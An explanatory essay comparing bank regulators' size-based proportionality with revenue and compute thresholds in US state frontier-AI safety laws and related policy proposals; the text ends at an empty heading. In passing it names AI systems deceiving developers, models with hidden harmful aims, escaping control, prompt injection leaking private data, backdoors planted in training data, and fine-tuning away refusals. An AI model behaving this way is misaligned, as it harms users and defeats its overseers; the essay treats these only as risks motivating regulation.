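# Should AI safety rules scale with a developer's size, as bank rules do?

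## Why financial regulators ask more of large firms

Proportionality is the principle that a firm's legal obligations should match the risk it poses. Bank regulators apply it widely, and in practice they judge risk largely by size. A bank with a trillion dollars in assets must follow more rules than a small savings bank and is supervised far more closely. Lawmakers have begun to draw similar lines for artificial intelligence. California, New York and Illinois now place their heaviest duties for the most advanced AI models on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Whether such a line makes sense for AI depends on why financial regulators draw it and whether those reasons also apply to AI developers.

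### What prudential regulation does

Prudential regulation is the rules and supervision meant to keep financial firms solvent and the financial system stable. Banks need it because customers can withdraw deposits at any time, while the mortgages and business loans those deposits fund take years to repay. A bank can fail if so many of its loans go bad that it owes more than it owns, or if depositors ask for their money faster than it can raise cash.

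Capital rules guard against losses from bad loans. Farag, Harland and Nixon (2013) explain in the Bank of England's *Bank capital and liquidity* that capital is a form of funding, mostly from shareholders, that absorbs losses before they reach depositors. It is not money that a bank sets aside. Liquidity rules guard against runs by requiring a bank to hold enough cash, or assets it can quickly turn into cash. Regulators write these rules, and supervisors, often in the same agency, examine individual banks and press their managers to fix problems.

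A bank's owners have a reason to keep it alive, since they lose their investment if it fails, but they have little reason to count the losses of strangers. The Bank of England's *Why do we regulate banks?* says that banks may not think about how their decisions affect other banks, the financial system or wider society. Economists call these losses to outsiders externalities. A failure externality is the part of the harm from a firm's failure that falls on people other than its owners and contract partners. For example, a builder may be unable to get a loan because a bank he never dealt with has collapsed and made other banks afraid to lend.

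Scaling rules to a bank's size is more recent than prudential regulation itself. In *Rethinking the Aims of Prudential Regulation*, a speech he gave as a governor of the US Federal Reserve, Tarullo (2014) described the American approach before the financial crisis of 2007–09 as "unitary". The government insured deposits to prevent runs, which gave insured depositors less reason to care how their bank used the money. The law therefore restrained banks' risk-taking, and it applied much the same principles to a community bank as to a trillion-dollar holding company. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 changed this by adding financial stability as an aim and tying banks' duties to the size of their assets. Tarullo (2015), testifying to the Senate, listed statutory thresholds at $1 billion, $10 billion and $50 billion in assets. Above these, the Federal Reserve had added stricter tiers for banks with $250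 billion and for eight banks of global importance. The thresholds have since changed, but the rules are still tiered by size.

### The Basel approach

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a body of central banks and supervisors that writes global banking standards, has 29 core principles that apply to every bank in every country. Its *Introduction to the Core Principles* (2024) states that even the smallest bank must meet minimum capital and liquidity standards and have effective governance and risk management. Supervisors spend more time on larger, more complex or riskier banks.

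The Committee wrote the fuller standards, including the Basel III package that followed the crisis, for internationally active banks. National authorities can tailor them for other banks according to "size, complexity and risk profile". The Committee has deliberately never defined these criteria, as Beissinger, Coelho and Zamil (2026) note in *Simple, resilient and proportional*, a study for the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute.

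Regulators are supposed to simplify rules for small banks without making those rules lenient. The Basel Committee's *High-level considerations on proportionality* (2022) advises authorities to make simpler rules more conservative, because a simple rule tracks a bank's actual risks less closely and needs a wider margin. In Switzerland, large banks calculate their required capital by weighting each asset by its risk, which takes models, data and staff. Qualifying small banks can skip the weighting if they keep a leverage ratio (capital divided by total exposures) of at least 8 percent, according to the Bank of England's *A strong and simple prudential framework for non-systemic banks and building societies* (2021). The general Basel minimum for that ratio is 3 percent.

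The Basel Committee sets extra requirements for banks whose collapse could damage the world economy. Under its *Global systemically important banks* (2021), supervisors score the largest banks in five equally weighted categories: size, cross-border activity, interconnectedness with other financial firms, complexity, and how hard the bank would be to replace. The size score is the bank's share of the total exposures of a sample that includes the world's 75 largest banks, multiplied by 10,000. A bank with 3 percent of the exposures scores 300 on size, which adds 60 points to its overall score, the average of the five categories. Banks that score at least 130 overall must be able to absorb more losses, and the requirement rises in steps with the score. A bank that scored nothing in the other categories would need about 6.5 percent of the sample's exposures to reach that threshold.

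### Why size became the yardstick

The Committee's method for the largest banks gives size only a fifth of the weight. Size matters more in the rules for small banks. Beissinger and colleagues compared the regimes for small banks in Brazil, China, the European Union, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States, and found that asset size was the only eligibility criterion common to all six, though the thresholds differed substantially. Some authorities also cap a bank's trading activity, require it to do most of its business at home, set a minimum leverage ratio for entry to the simpler regime, or consider supervisors' conclusions about the bank.

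The benefits of qualifying as a small bank also differ. The EU shortens small banks' reporting forms and public disclosures but keeps capital and liquidity requirements broadly similar for all banks. The United States and Switzerland let small banks meet a higher leverage ratio instead of risk-weighted capital rules. China drops the extra capital buffers and the capital requirement for trading risk, and in exchange sets a higher minimum for the best-quality capital. Two of the six jurisdictions exempt small banks from numerical liquidity requirements.

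Regulators rely on assets partly because the figure is easy to obtain and hard to dispute. Marsh (2025), in the Kansas City Fed's *How should bank supervision and regulation be tailored*, concedes that size can be misleading, since some small banks run unusual and risky businesses and some fairly large ones only take deposits and lend. A definition based on each bank's activities would sort them better, but it would require more data and lead to more disputes. He then compares two definitions of a community bank. One includes every bank below $10 billion in assets, and the other, from the US deposit insurer, also considers geography, loan concentration and business model. The two classified roughly 2,000 banks differently in the 1980s, but only 204 recently. Assets are a decent proxy for the things regulators care about because, in banking, those things happen to be correlated. A regulator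 using this method in another industry would have to check whether the same is true there.

The Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line* warns that a single size threshold can create "cliff" effects, where a small change in a firm's size brings a large change in its duties and firms adjust their behaviour to stay below the threshold. Bank supervisors reduce this problem by also using judgement. Tarullo told the Senate that the Federal Reserve had placed two banks specialising in payment processing and custody (safekeeping securities for other investors) in its most closely supervised group, while leaving out three regional banks with larger balance sheets. The two banks were included despite their smaller size because so much of the financial system relied on them.

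### How AI models are made and released

A bank takes deposits, makes loans and carries most of the resulting risk on one balance sheet. In AI, several firms often share the equivalent work, so it helps to know which firm does what.

A general-purpose AI model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. To train it, a developer feeds it huge amounts of text, code and images. For text, the model predicts the next fragment, then software measures how wrong the prediction was and adjusts the weights slightly to make that error less likely. The developer repeats this an immense number of times on thousands of specialised chips. Few companies can pay for the largest training runs. The size of a run is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are the individual calculations it performs. Some laws use a compute threshold, a set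 number of FLOP, to decide which models they cover.

The developer then refines the model in a stage called post-training. Human raters or other models judge its answers, and further training makes it more likely to give useful answers and less likely to comply with dangerous requests. Gains in capability increasingly come from this stage, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online news report on an international scientific assessment of AI risks. The finished product can serve as a base model, a general model that others adapt for their own purposes.

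Developers then release the model in different ways. Some keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an app or a programming interface. They can inspect and filter requests, close a customer's account, or withdraw the model. Others publish the weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own or rented machines, and modify it. The developer has no practical way to recall the copies or see what people do with them.

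Modification usually means fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, usually at a small fraction of the original cost. A law firm might fine-tune a model on contracts, and a hospital might use clinical notes. Some developers let customers fine-tune closed models through a service that the developer runs and can police. Developers can't police fine-tuning this way when a model's weights are open, so anyone can try to train away its refusals. A model made by fine-tuning a base model, merging it with another or otherwise altering it is called a derivative model.

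Finally, a deployer builds the model into a product or workflow, writes its standing instructions, connects it to databases, email or other software, and decides who may use it. The deployer may be the original developer, a fine-tuner, or a company that has never trained a model.

The *International AI Safety Report*, in a November 2025 update chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes developers combining safeguards in training, in deployment and in monitoring after deployment, so that the failure of one does less damage. A developer that keeps its model closed can operate all of these safeguards. But if a very large company trains and publishes a model, a three-person start-up fine-tunes it, and a clinic offers it to patients, no one firm controls every safeguard, and the result of applying a size threshold depends on which firm's size is counted.

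### Harm to outsiders

Financial regulators have three arguments for asking more of large firms, all of which Tarullo used in his 2014 speech. The first concerns the harm a firm can do, the second concerns the burden that rules impose on it, and the third concerns how an agency with limited staff can administer those rules. One argument can hold where another fails. If small developers turned out to be as dangerous as large ones, a regulator might still give them shorter forms to fill in. If compliance turned out to be cheap for every firm, a regulator might still have only enough inspectors for ten firms.

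The argument from harm is the best known. Tarullo describes the failure of a very large bank spreading either like dominoes, as each default weakens the next bank, or by contagion, as fear drives investors away from similar firms. The Basel Committee's rules for global banks give reasons why the damage grows with size: other banks cannot quickly take over a large bank's business, and its collapse is more likely to shake confidence in the whole system. Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

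1. When a bank fails, outsiders bear part of the loss.
2. Its owners and managers do not fully count that loss when they decide how much risk to take.
3. The loss to outsiders grows with the size of the bank.
4. Small banks are not so much likelier to fail that the difference cancels out the third premise.
5. Small banks do not fail together often enough to do the damage of one large failure.

If all five are true, regulators should insist on a lower chance of failure at large banks than at small ones.

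The fourth premise is needed because expected harm is the probability of failure multiplied by the resulting loss. The Basel score for global banks is designed to measure only the loss. Marsh points out that small banks may well fail more often, because their loans are concentrated in one region or trade. But if the loss to outsiders rises in proportion to assets, a bank that is a thousand times larger and half as likely to fail has five hundred times the expected harm. The fifth premise relates to Tarullo's worry that several mid-sized banks failing at once could leave whole regions short of credit, even without a national crisis. Small banks have also failed in clusters at times.

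Applying the argument to AI requires a different definition of "failure". A bank fails when it cannot pay its debts. An AI developer could go bankrupt and harm hardly anyone but its investors, staff and customers, while a thriving one could release a model that helps somebody attack a power grid. For AI, the relevant failure is one of safety, in which a model causes serious harm to outsiders through misuse, malfunction or loss of control. The argument then depends on four conditions. First, the harm from such a failure must grow with the developer's revenue, or with something that revenue tracks, such as how many people use its models or how capable a model it can afford to train. Second, a small firm must not be able to get a comparably dangerous model by downloading and altering someone else's. Third, small developers must not be so much more careless that their accidents, though smaller,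 are frequent enough to do as much harm in total. Fourth, small developers' accidents must not happen together, as they might if hundreds of products inherited one flaw from the same base model.

Regulators are also stricter with the largest banks because creditors may expect the government to rescue them if they fail. Creditors who expect a rescue lend to a bank too cheaply and monitor it too little, which allows it to take more risk. This reason applies to AI only if investors in the largest developers expect the same protection.

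### The burden of compliance

Part of the cost of complying with a rule is the same for firms of all sizes. Every firm has to read the rule, work out what it means for the business and set up a system to show that it complies. The rest of the cost rises in proportion to a firm's assets, so compliance costs smaller firms more per dollar of assets. A fixed cost of $1 million is 1 percent of the assets of a $100 million bank and 0.001 percent of those of a $100 billion bank.

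But a fixed cost does not by itself justify relief. The Bank of England's paper defines the "complexity problem" as the costs of a requirement being higher, relative to its public benefits, for small firms than for large ones. The benefit, in safety and stability, therefore matters as much as the cost. For banks, the benefit is plausibly smaller at small firms, because a small bank's failure does less damage and because regulators designed many requirements around risks that mainly large banks run. If a rule instead prevented the same amount of harm at every firm, it would be most cost-effective at the smallest firm, where the total cost, *F* + *vA*, is lowest. That firm might still be unable to afford to comply, and losing it might hurt its customers and competition, but these would be separate reasons for relief.

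Many regulators argue that complex rules can harm small banks. Tarullo worried that community banks, which do much of the lending to small businesses, might disappear from rural areas. In *Proportionality in banking regulation*, a speech by the Financial Stability Institute's chairman, Restoy (2018) said he knew of no compelling evidence that people found credit harder to get in countries with a few dominant banks. He put more weight on competition, because complex rules that do little for safety at a small bank put it at a disadvantage against larger rivals. He added that relief must not weaken a bank's ability to absorb losses or reward banks for staying small. The Bank of England's paper raises the same concern about growth, since a bank that expands out of a simple regime has to pay to learn a complicated one.

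The burden argument holds for AI only if a good part of the cost of safety duties, such as writing a safety plan, testing models for dangerous abilities and reporting incidents, is the same for small developers as for large ones. It must also be true either that these duties prevent less harm at small developers or that losing small developers would hurt the public more than the added safety would help it. Any relief also has to leave companies room to grow, or a promising one may stay just below the size limit to keep it.

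### The supervisors' time

Restoy says that proportionality in regulation and proportionality in supervision "should not be conflated". In regulation, the writing of rules, it is meant to save firms money. In supervision, it is meant to save the authorities' scarce resources, because an examiner who spends a month at a village bank has less time for a bank whose collapse would affect other countries.

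The American figures in Tarullo's speech show why this is persuasive in banking. About 5,700 community banks made up 98 percent of the country's insured commercial banks but held just under 20 percent of commercial bank assets. Fewer than a hundred firms held the remaining 80 percent. If risk to the system roughly follows assets, supervisors can cover most of it by watching a few firms, which they can identify from published accounts.

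The argument assumes that there are more firms than the agency can examine closely, that most of the risk lies in a few of them, and that the agency can easily identify those few by size. It also assumes that an hour spent at a large firm reduces risk at least as much as an hour spent at a small one. That is open to doubt, because a large firm may already employ hundreds of risk managers. The argument does not assume that small firms are harmless, nor does it justify ignoring them. In its advice on proportionality, the Basel Committee expects supervisors to know enough about every bank's risks to notice when they change. Restoy mentions the worry that less frequent reporting by small banks could make such changes harder to notice.

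An AI regulator could borrow this reasoning if there were many developers, if serious risk were concentrated among a few of them, and if revenue identified those few. It would also need a way to find out about the others. A bank needs a licence before it can take deposits, so its supervisor knows it exists. An AI regulator may never learn of someone who downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it on rented chips.

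## The case for regulating the largest developers

People who want AI safety rules to concentrate on the largest developers accept that a regulator will miss some small ones, but argue that the newest and least understood risks arise inside a handful of companies, which any regulator can find. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the fullest case for this view in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They focus on the most advanced general-purpose systems, which may soon be able to deceive their developers, commit crimes on their own, or help people launch large cyberattacks and build biological weapons. These systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to build, and Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten US companies are building them.

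A lawmaker has to choose what brings a company under a safety law. It could be a property of a model, such as the amount of computation used to train it, or a use, such as screening job applicants. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a property of the company, such as its yearly spending on AI research, an approach they call entity-based regulation. They would keep some rules for models and uses but give them a smaller role.

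### Why regulate the firm

The argument for regulating the largest developers starts from the claim that much of the danger lies in how a company operates and can't be found by examining one model. A rule about the properties of models would not cover such dangers. For example, a developer might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds its own models. It might also hire a saboteur without proper checks, or quietly abolish the internal committee that was supposed to catch such problems.

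Models can also be dangerous in combination. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer whose best model is a skilled autonomous agent with no knowledge of how to make biological weapons, while a much weaker model has some. Tests of each model alone might find little to worry about, but the two together could be a serious threat. A developer might also use a model with hidden harmful aims to train its successors or to watch for security breaches, and the fault would then spread through the company.

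Models change faster than companies do. Developers constantly fine-tune their models, combine them, and connect them to other software. If a law requires a safety report for every new model, someone has to decide which changes produce a new model. Under an entity-based law, a company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in its models. It would also report major decisions between those reports, whether or not it called the result a new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that training compute is becoming a poorer guide to what a model can do, while the leading companies and their budgets change slowly enough for legislators to follow.

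Lawmakers could try to avoid this problem by covering any model with dangerous abilities. But experts still disagree about which abilities are dangerous and how to measure them, and a developer could stay outside the law by not testing for them. A company covered because of its spending would not escape the law by skipping the tests. This matters to Ball and Ramakrishnan because they think the main purpose of regulation for now is perhaps to gather evidence about the risks.

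Ball and Ramakrishnan then compare AI with medicines and banking. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its manufacturer does after shipping it, so regulators can approve drugs one by one. A bank provides a continuing service, and a breakdown in its procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Regulators therefore supervise the bank as a whole, although consumer protection laws also cover some of its products. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks, because a model that was safe at launch needs constant monitoring as people find new ways to attack it. The comparison works best for closed models, which the developer still runs and can correct.

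### Why regulate the large ones

The argument so far applies to companies of any size. A ten-person laboratory can also be careless with its secrets, and bank supervisors examine even small banks as whole firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan need further reasons to justify a size threshold. The reasons they give match the three used in finance, which are harm to outsiders, the burden of compliance and the supervisors' time.

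They claim that widely deployed AI systems "could easily pose systemic risks similar to those of large financial institutions". They describe a system that handles billions of dollars of commerce a day and serves hundreds of millions of people, businesses and government agencies. Users might find a way around its safeguards. Someone might plant instructions on a web page that trick the system into revealing private data. An attacker might have slipped messages into the training data that make the model malfunction when a certain event occurs. Any of these attacks could disrupt a great many organisations at once, even if the model had no special ability to cause catastrophes.

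Ball and Ramakrishnan's scenario resembles the reasoning behind the Basel Committee's rules for global banks, which consider a bank's connections and how hard it would be to replace. But they do not estimate how likely the scenario is or how much damage it would do. The harm they describe also depends on how many people rely on a system, which suggests a different threshold from the one they propose, research spending. A company can spend a billion dollars before it has any customers, and a cheaply built model can become popular. Spending fits better with their other claim about harm, that the least understood capabilities appear first at the companies that spend the most.

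Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. The research must aim at models that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks at least about as well as a typical human. Because planned spending counts, the duties could begin before a company finishes its first large model. They offer the $1 billion figure only as an illustration. Lawmakers could choose another amount, count only spending on computing power, or combine spending with a compute threshold.

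A high threshold spares start-ups the cost of compliance, which reduces the pressure on them to sell to larger rivals or leave the market. It also directs the government's limited technical expertise to the companies that Ball and Ramakrishnan think need it most. They leave open what those companies should have to do. The requirements could be as light as publishing information about their riskiest activities, or as heavy as the licences and continuous inspections that apply to nuclear power plants. In between, a developer might have to appoint a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board.

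One objection is that a company could divide its research among several subsidiaries so that none reached $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that other areas of law already deal with this. Banking regulators, for example, check whether firms are under common control. With so few companies at the frontier, an attempt to split one up would also be easy to notice.

Ball and Ramakrishnan find it harder to answer the objection that the law would cover too few developers. If dangerous capabilities spread, models well behind the frontier might help many people build biological weapons. They argue that the largest developers would still need their own rules, because their systems would pose additional risks. For everyone else, they write, "we do not have any very good answer". A second entity-based law might work if only a few smaller firms were building the dangerous systems, but they doubt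 that the number would stay small. Strict limits on owning and using powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without close international cooperation. They are more confident about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure, partly by using frontier models.

Their argument is therefore strongest for risks that appear first at the largest companies, and only while those risks stay there. Their own account of recent progress suggests that they may not stay there long. OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its own reasoning model, R1, the following January.

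### The two-part test in three states

California, New York and Illinois combine the two kinds of trigger. In all three states, a frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including any fine-tuning or other later training by the developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Revenue from any business counts, so a retailer that trained such a model would include its shop sales.

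Most companies that work with AI fall outside both definitions. New York's law, for example, does not treat a company as a frontier developer if it only uses, hosts or builds applications on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Even so, the same firm's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, since developers of the most advanced models will offer them in those states as well as everywhere else.

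The laws target what they call catastrophic risk, a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A fall in share value does not count as property damage, so the definition leaves out the losses of a developer's own shareholders. This suggests the legislators were concerned with something close to a failure externality.

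Every frontier developer has some duties, whatever its revenue. When it releases a new model, it must publish a short transparency report with basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions. It must report critical safety incidents to the state, and tell the appropriate authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California and Illinois also forbid it to retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers.

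A large frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework describes how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, decides whether a model is safe to release, protects the weights from theft, responds to incidents, and manages risks from models it uses internally. The company must review it every year. Its transparency reports must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and outside evaluators' role in them. The company must also send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

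These duties are lighter than the ones large banks face. A bank regulator sets the minimum capital a bank must hold, but the three states let each developer choose the commitments in its framework and then require the developer to keep them. The state laws differ mainly in timing, audits and penalties.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028 |
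| Deadline for reporting most critical incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration of large frontier developers | None | Disclosure statement every two years, plus a share of the state's oversight costs | Disclosure statement every year, plus a share of the state's oversight costs |
| Independent audit of large frontier developers | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

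AGORA's archived copy of the Californian law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), contains no start date, so the law took effect on the state's default date, 1 January after its enactment. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the 2028 date only to the framework and the audit, so developers must begin publishing basic transparency reports and reporting incidents a year earlier. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the act on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

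The two tiers differ in penalties as well as duties. In all three states, only large frontier developers face civil penalties for failing to publish a report or disclose an incident. A company with a frontier model and $400 million in revenue would break the law by hiding a serious incident, but the state could not fine it under these provisions.

Published summaries of New York's law disagree about whom it covers. Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law* describes a law that covers models whose computing power cost more than $100 million, as well as models made by distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a larger one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a text with a compute-cost test on 19 December 2025, but she and legislative leaders had already agreed to replace it with the $500 million revenue requirement, according to National Law Review's *New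 York's RAISE Act* (2026). They did so through the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which repealed the original article. The new definition of a frontier model has no cost test and does not mention distillation.

Sources also differ on the start date. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* gives 1 July 2027, but the amending act and the current statute book, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), both give 1 January 2027.

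### How California reached $500 million

California's figure came out of political bargaining. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter bill that covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He then asked a group of academics and policy experts to recommend an approach, and Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, drew on their report for SB 53.

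An earlier version of SB 53 set the revenue threshold at $100 million. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a September hearing, lists the increase to $500 million among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators also dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and required only a much shorter transparency report from frontier developers below the new threshold. They removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. The analysis does not estimate how much risk comes from developers with revenue between $100 million and $500 million.

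California's bill has two tiers, with basic duties for all frontier developers and stricter ones for the "better-resourced" developers. The statute uses similar language when it directs the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year. The department must recommend changes that keep the definition of a frontier model at the frontier of AI development and that of a large frontier developer focused on "well-resourced" companies. The compute threshold is therefore meant to identify the risky models, and the revenue threshold is meant to identify the companies that can afford the full set of duties.

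The legislature stated in its findings that it wanted to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". But it added that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that new legislation might then be necessary. The department's yearly review gives legislators a regular occasion to revisit the thresholds. The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can act on them.

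### A federal version with bank-style examiners

In August 2026, the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for a federal law. The law would cover developers that have trained or begun to train a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. It has no revenue test, so a company with wealthy investors and few customers would face the same duties as an established one.

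ARI would limit the law to "a handful of well-resourced frontier developers" because it considers the most serious risks to be concentrated among them. It offers little evidence for this beyond the point that only the largest training runs reach the compute threshold. It also calls compute an imperfect proxy, since more efficient methods may let smaller runs match today's best models. The regulator would review the threshold on a fixed schedule and eventually replace it with a definition based on capabilities.

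The plan goes much further than the state laws for the companies it covers. The federal government would set minimum standards for safety frameworks and judge whether each framework was adequate. In an emergency, senior officials could halt the development or use of a model for 72 hours, but would need to ask a court for more time.

ARI wants a special team to supervise developers continuously, as the Federal Reserve does the largest banks. This team would examine how each developer works, while separate teams would test the models. ARI argues that the government needs both, because testing a model can reveal that it has crossed a danger threshold and the developer has done nothing in response, while examining the company can reveal that the developer never tested for it.

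This kind of close supervision is practical only for a small number of companies, and ARI expects more developers, more significant fine-tuning and more risks to check. The government would at first carry out every examination itself. Later, if a reliable market developed, accredited private firms could take over much of the checking of whether developers follow their own frameworks.

### Revenue thresholds without the argument from risk

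Some supporters of size thresholds base their case on competition rather than risk, including Guido Appenzeller and Matt Perault of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups. In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) argue that complex safety rules would force start-ups to spend money on lawyers and accountants instead of products. Large companies could absorb the cost more easily, they say, so the market would become more concentrated and consumers would have fewer choices.

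They favour measuring size by revenue because it shows that a company has succeeded in the market and can pay for compliance. They consider training costs a poor guide to this, since a start-up may have to raise and spend huge sums to compete at all. Training costs are also hard to assign when several companies contribute to one model. For example, DeepSeek made one model by fine-tuning one of Meta's open-weight Llama models on reasoning examples. They estimate that the last training run cost less than $1,000, while all the related research at both companies cost close to $1 billion, and a regulator could defend using either figure.

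They care as much about the level of the threshold as about its type. They criticise a Colorado proposal with a $5 million revenue threshold because it would cover many start-ups. They look more favourably on a Texas proposal that set the threshold at $100 billion, 200 times the $500 million that the three states later chose.

Revenue measures how much customers pay for AI, which is not quite the same as how they use it, since a harmless application can earn more than a dangerous one. Appenzeller and Perault nevertheless present revenue as a measure of use, in contrast to compute and training costs, which measure how developers build AI. Revenue also does not measure the harms that regulation is supposed to prevent, though they criticize the other thresholds for measuring inputs instead of those harms. Revenue suits their purpose because they want to identify companies that can bear the cost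 of regulation. Their argument does not imply that a start-up's model is safer than a large company's.

These positions would treat a new company with plenty of money and few sales differently. Suppose it spent $1.2 billion on AI research last year, including $400 million on training, one of its training runs exceeded 10^26 operations, and its revenue was $50 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law and ARI's would both cover it. In California, New York and Illinois, it would owe only the basic duties. The revenue thresholds that Appenzeller and Perault favour would exempt it.

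## The case for judging the model or its use

Many critics of size thresholds think the law should depend on what a model can do or how people use it, because regulators can't infer either from a company's revenue. Governor Newsom used both arguments when he vetoed SB 1047. Besides his point about smaller, specialised models, he objected that the bill did not take into account whether anyone was using a system in a high-risk setting or to make critical decisions.

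The experts Governor Gavin Newsom asked for advice were sceptical of using company size. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) concluded in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that generic thresholds based on the developer "seem to be generally undesirable". SB 53, which drew on their work, still includes a developer-based threshold, but it applies only to companies that also pass a compute threshold.

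### Four things a threshold can measure

Bommasani and colleagues divide thresholds into four types. The first measures the developer, for example by its headcount or revenue. The second measures what went into a model, such as training compute. The third measures how well the model does on tests, such as finding software vulnerabilities. The fourth measures the model's impact, meaning how many people or businesses use it and for what. All four have precedents in other fields. US workplace-safety rules exempt businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping certain injury logs, and the EU's Digital Services Act imposes extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

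Rules based on a developer's size can miss companies that matter. Bommasani and colleagues' main example is DeepSeek, a small company whose models have been hugely influential. They add that even OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI may be relatively small by conventional measures such as headcount. The same measures can also bring in a huge company from another industry that is only experimenting with AI. The three state laws can still miss small, influential developers, but they largely avoid bringing in companies that are only experimenting, because a retailer with billions in sales has no obligations under them until it begins training a frontier model.

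DeepSeek shows that a company with a small staff can build an important model, but not that it can do so with little money. It grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, and Appenzeller and Perault put the cost of all the research behind one of its models, including Meta's share, at close to $1 billion. A low enough threshold for research spending might catch a developer that a headcount or revenue threshold would miss.

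Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing what to measure based on the rule's purpose. A legislature that wants to protect start-ups can sensibly use headcount or revenue. One that wants to prevent misuse should look at test results, and one that fears widespread disruption should look at impact. By this standard, California's $500 million threshold is a reasonable way to identify companies that can afford the full set of duties, but it identifies dangerous models poorly.

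| Threshold based on | Main difficulty | Bommasani and colleagues' view |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Misses small but capable developers and may catch large companies in other industries | Generally undesirable in its generic form |
| Cost, such as training compute | Needs frequent updating and ignores how widely people use the model | Should not stand alone; may work best as a first filter |
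| Results of risk tests | Results arrive only after training, and it is unclear which tests to trust | Promising, with practical problems |
| Impact | Figures arrive only after release, and developers of open models may not have them | Promising, with practical problems |

Timing matters because some duties have to begin early. A regulator can't expect a developer to have handled its training data in a particular way if the developer learns only after release that the law applies. Outsiders should also be able to check the figure. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier AI policy in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether the rules covered them, and many showed no sign of complying. The measures closest to the danger are therefore often the hardest to use before a model is released.

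### How a compute threshold works

Engineers estimate the training compute of a typical language model by multiplying its number of parameters by the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in its training data. They then multiply by six, because processing each token and adjusting the weights takes about six operations per parameter.

DeepSeek's V3, the base model for its R1 reasoning model, shows how this works. According to DeepSeek's technical report, V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore:

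6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

That is about a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25 and a thirtieth of the 10^26 threshold in the American state laws. The best-known example of a small but capable developer is therefore a problem for supporters of compute thresholds too.

Compute still has practical advantages. A developer can estimate it before training starts, so it knows early which duties to expect. The methods for measuring it are fairly well established, and data centre operators may be able to confirm the figure. For years it also tracked capability well, since developers improved their models largely by making them bigger and training them on more data. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes that period as one in which a few large laboratories ran a few very long computations, and the results defined the frontier.

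Ball and Ramakrishnan note that most supporters of SB 1047 treated its threshold of 10^26 operations as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. Nobody had found that models become dangerous at that level. The Biden administration had first used the threshold in a 2023 executive order, when no model on the market had reached it, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

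### Why training compute has become a weaker guide

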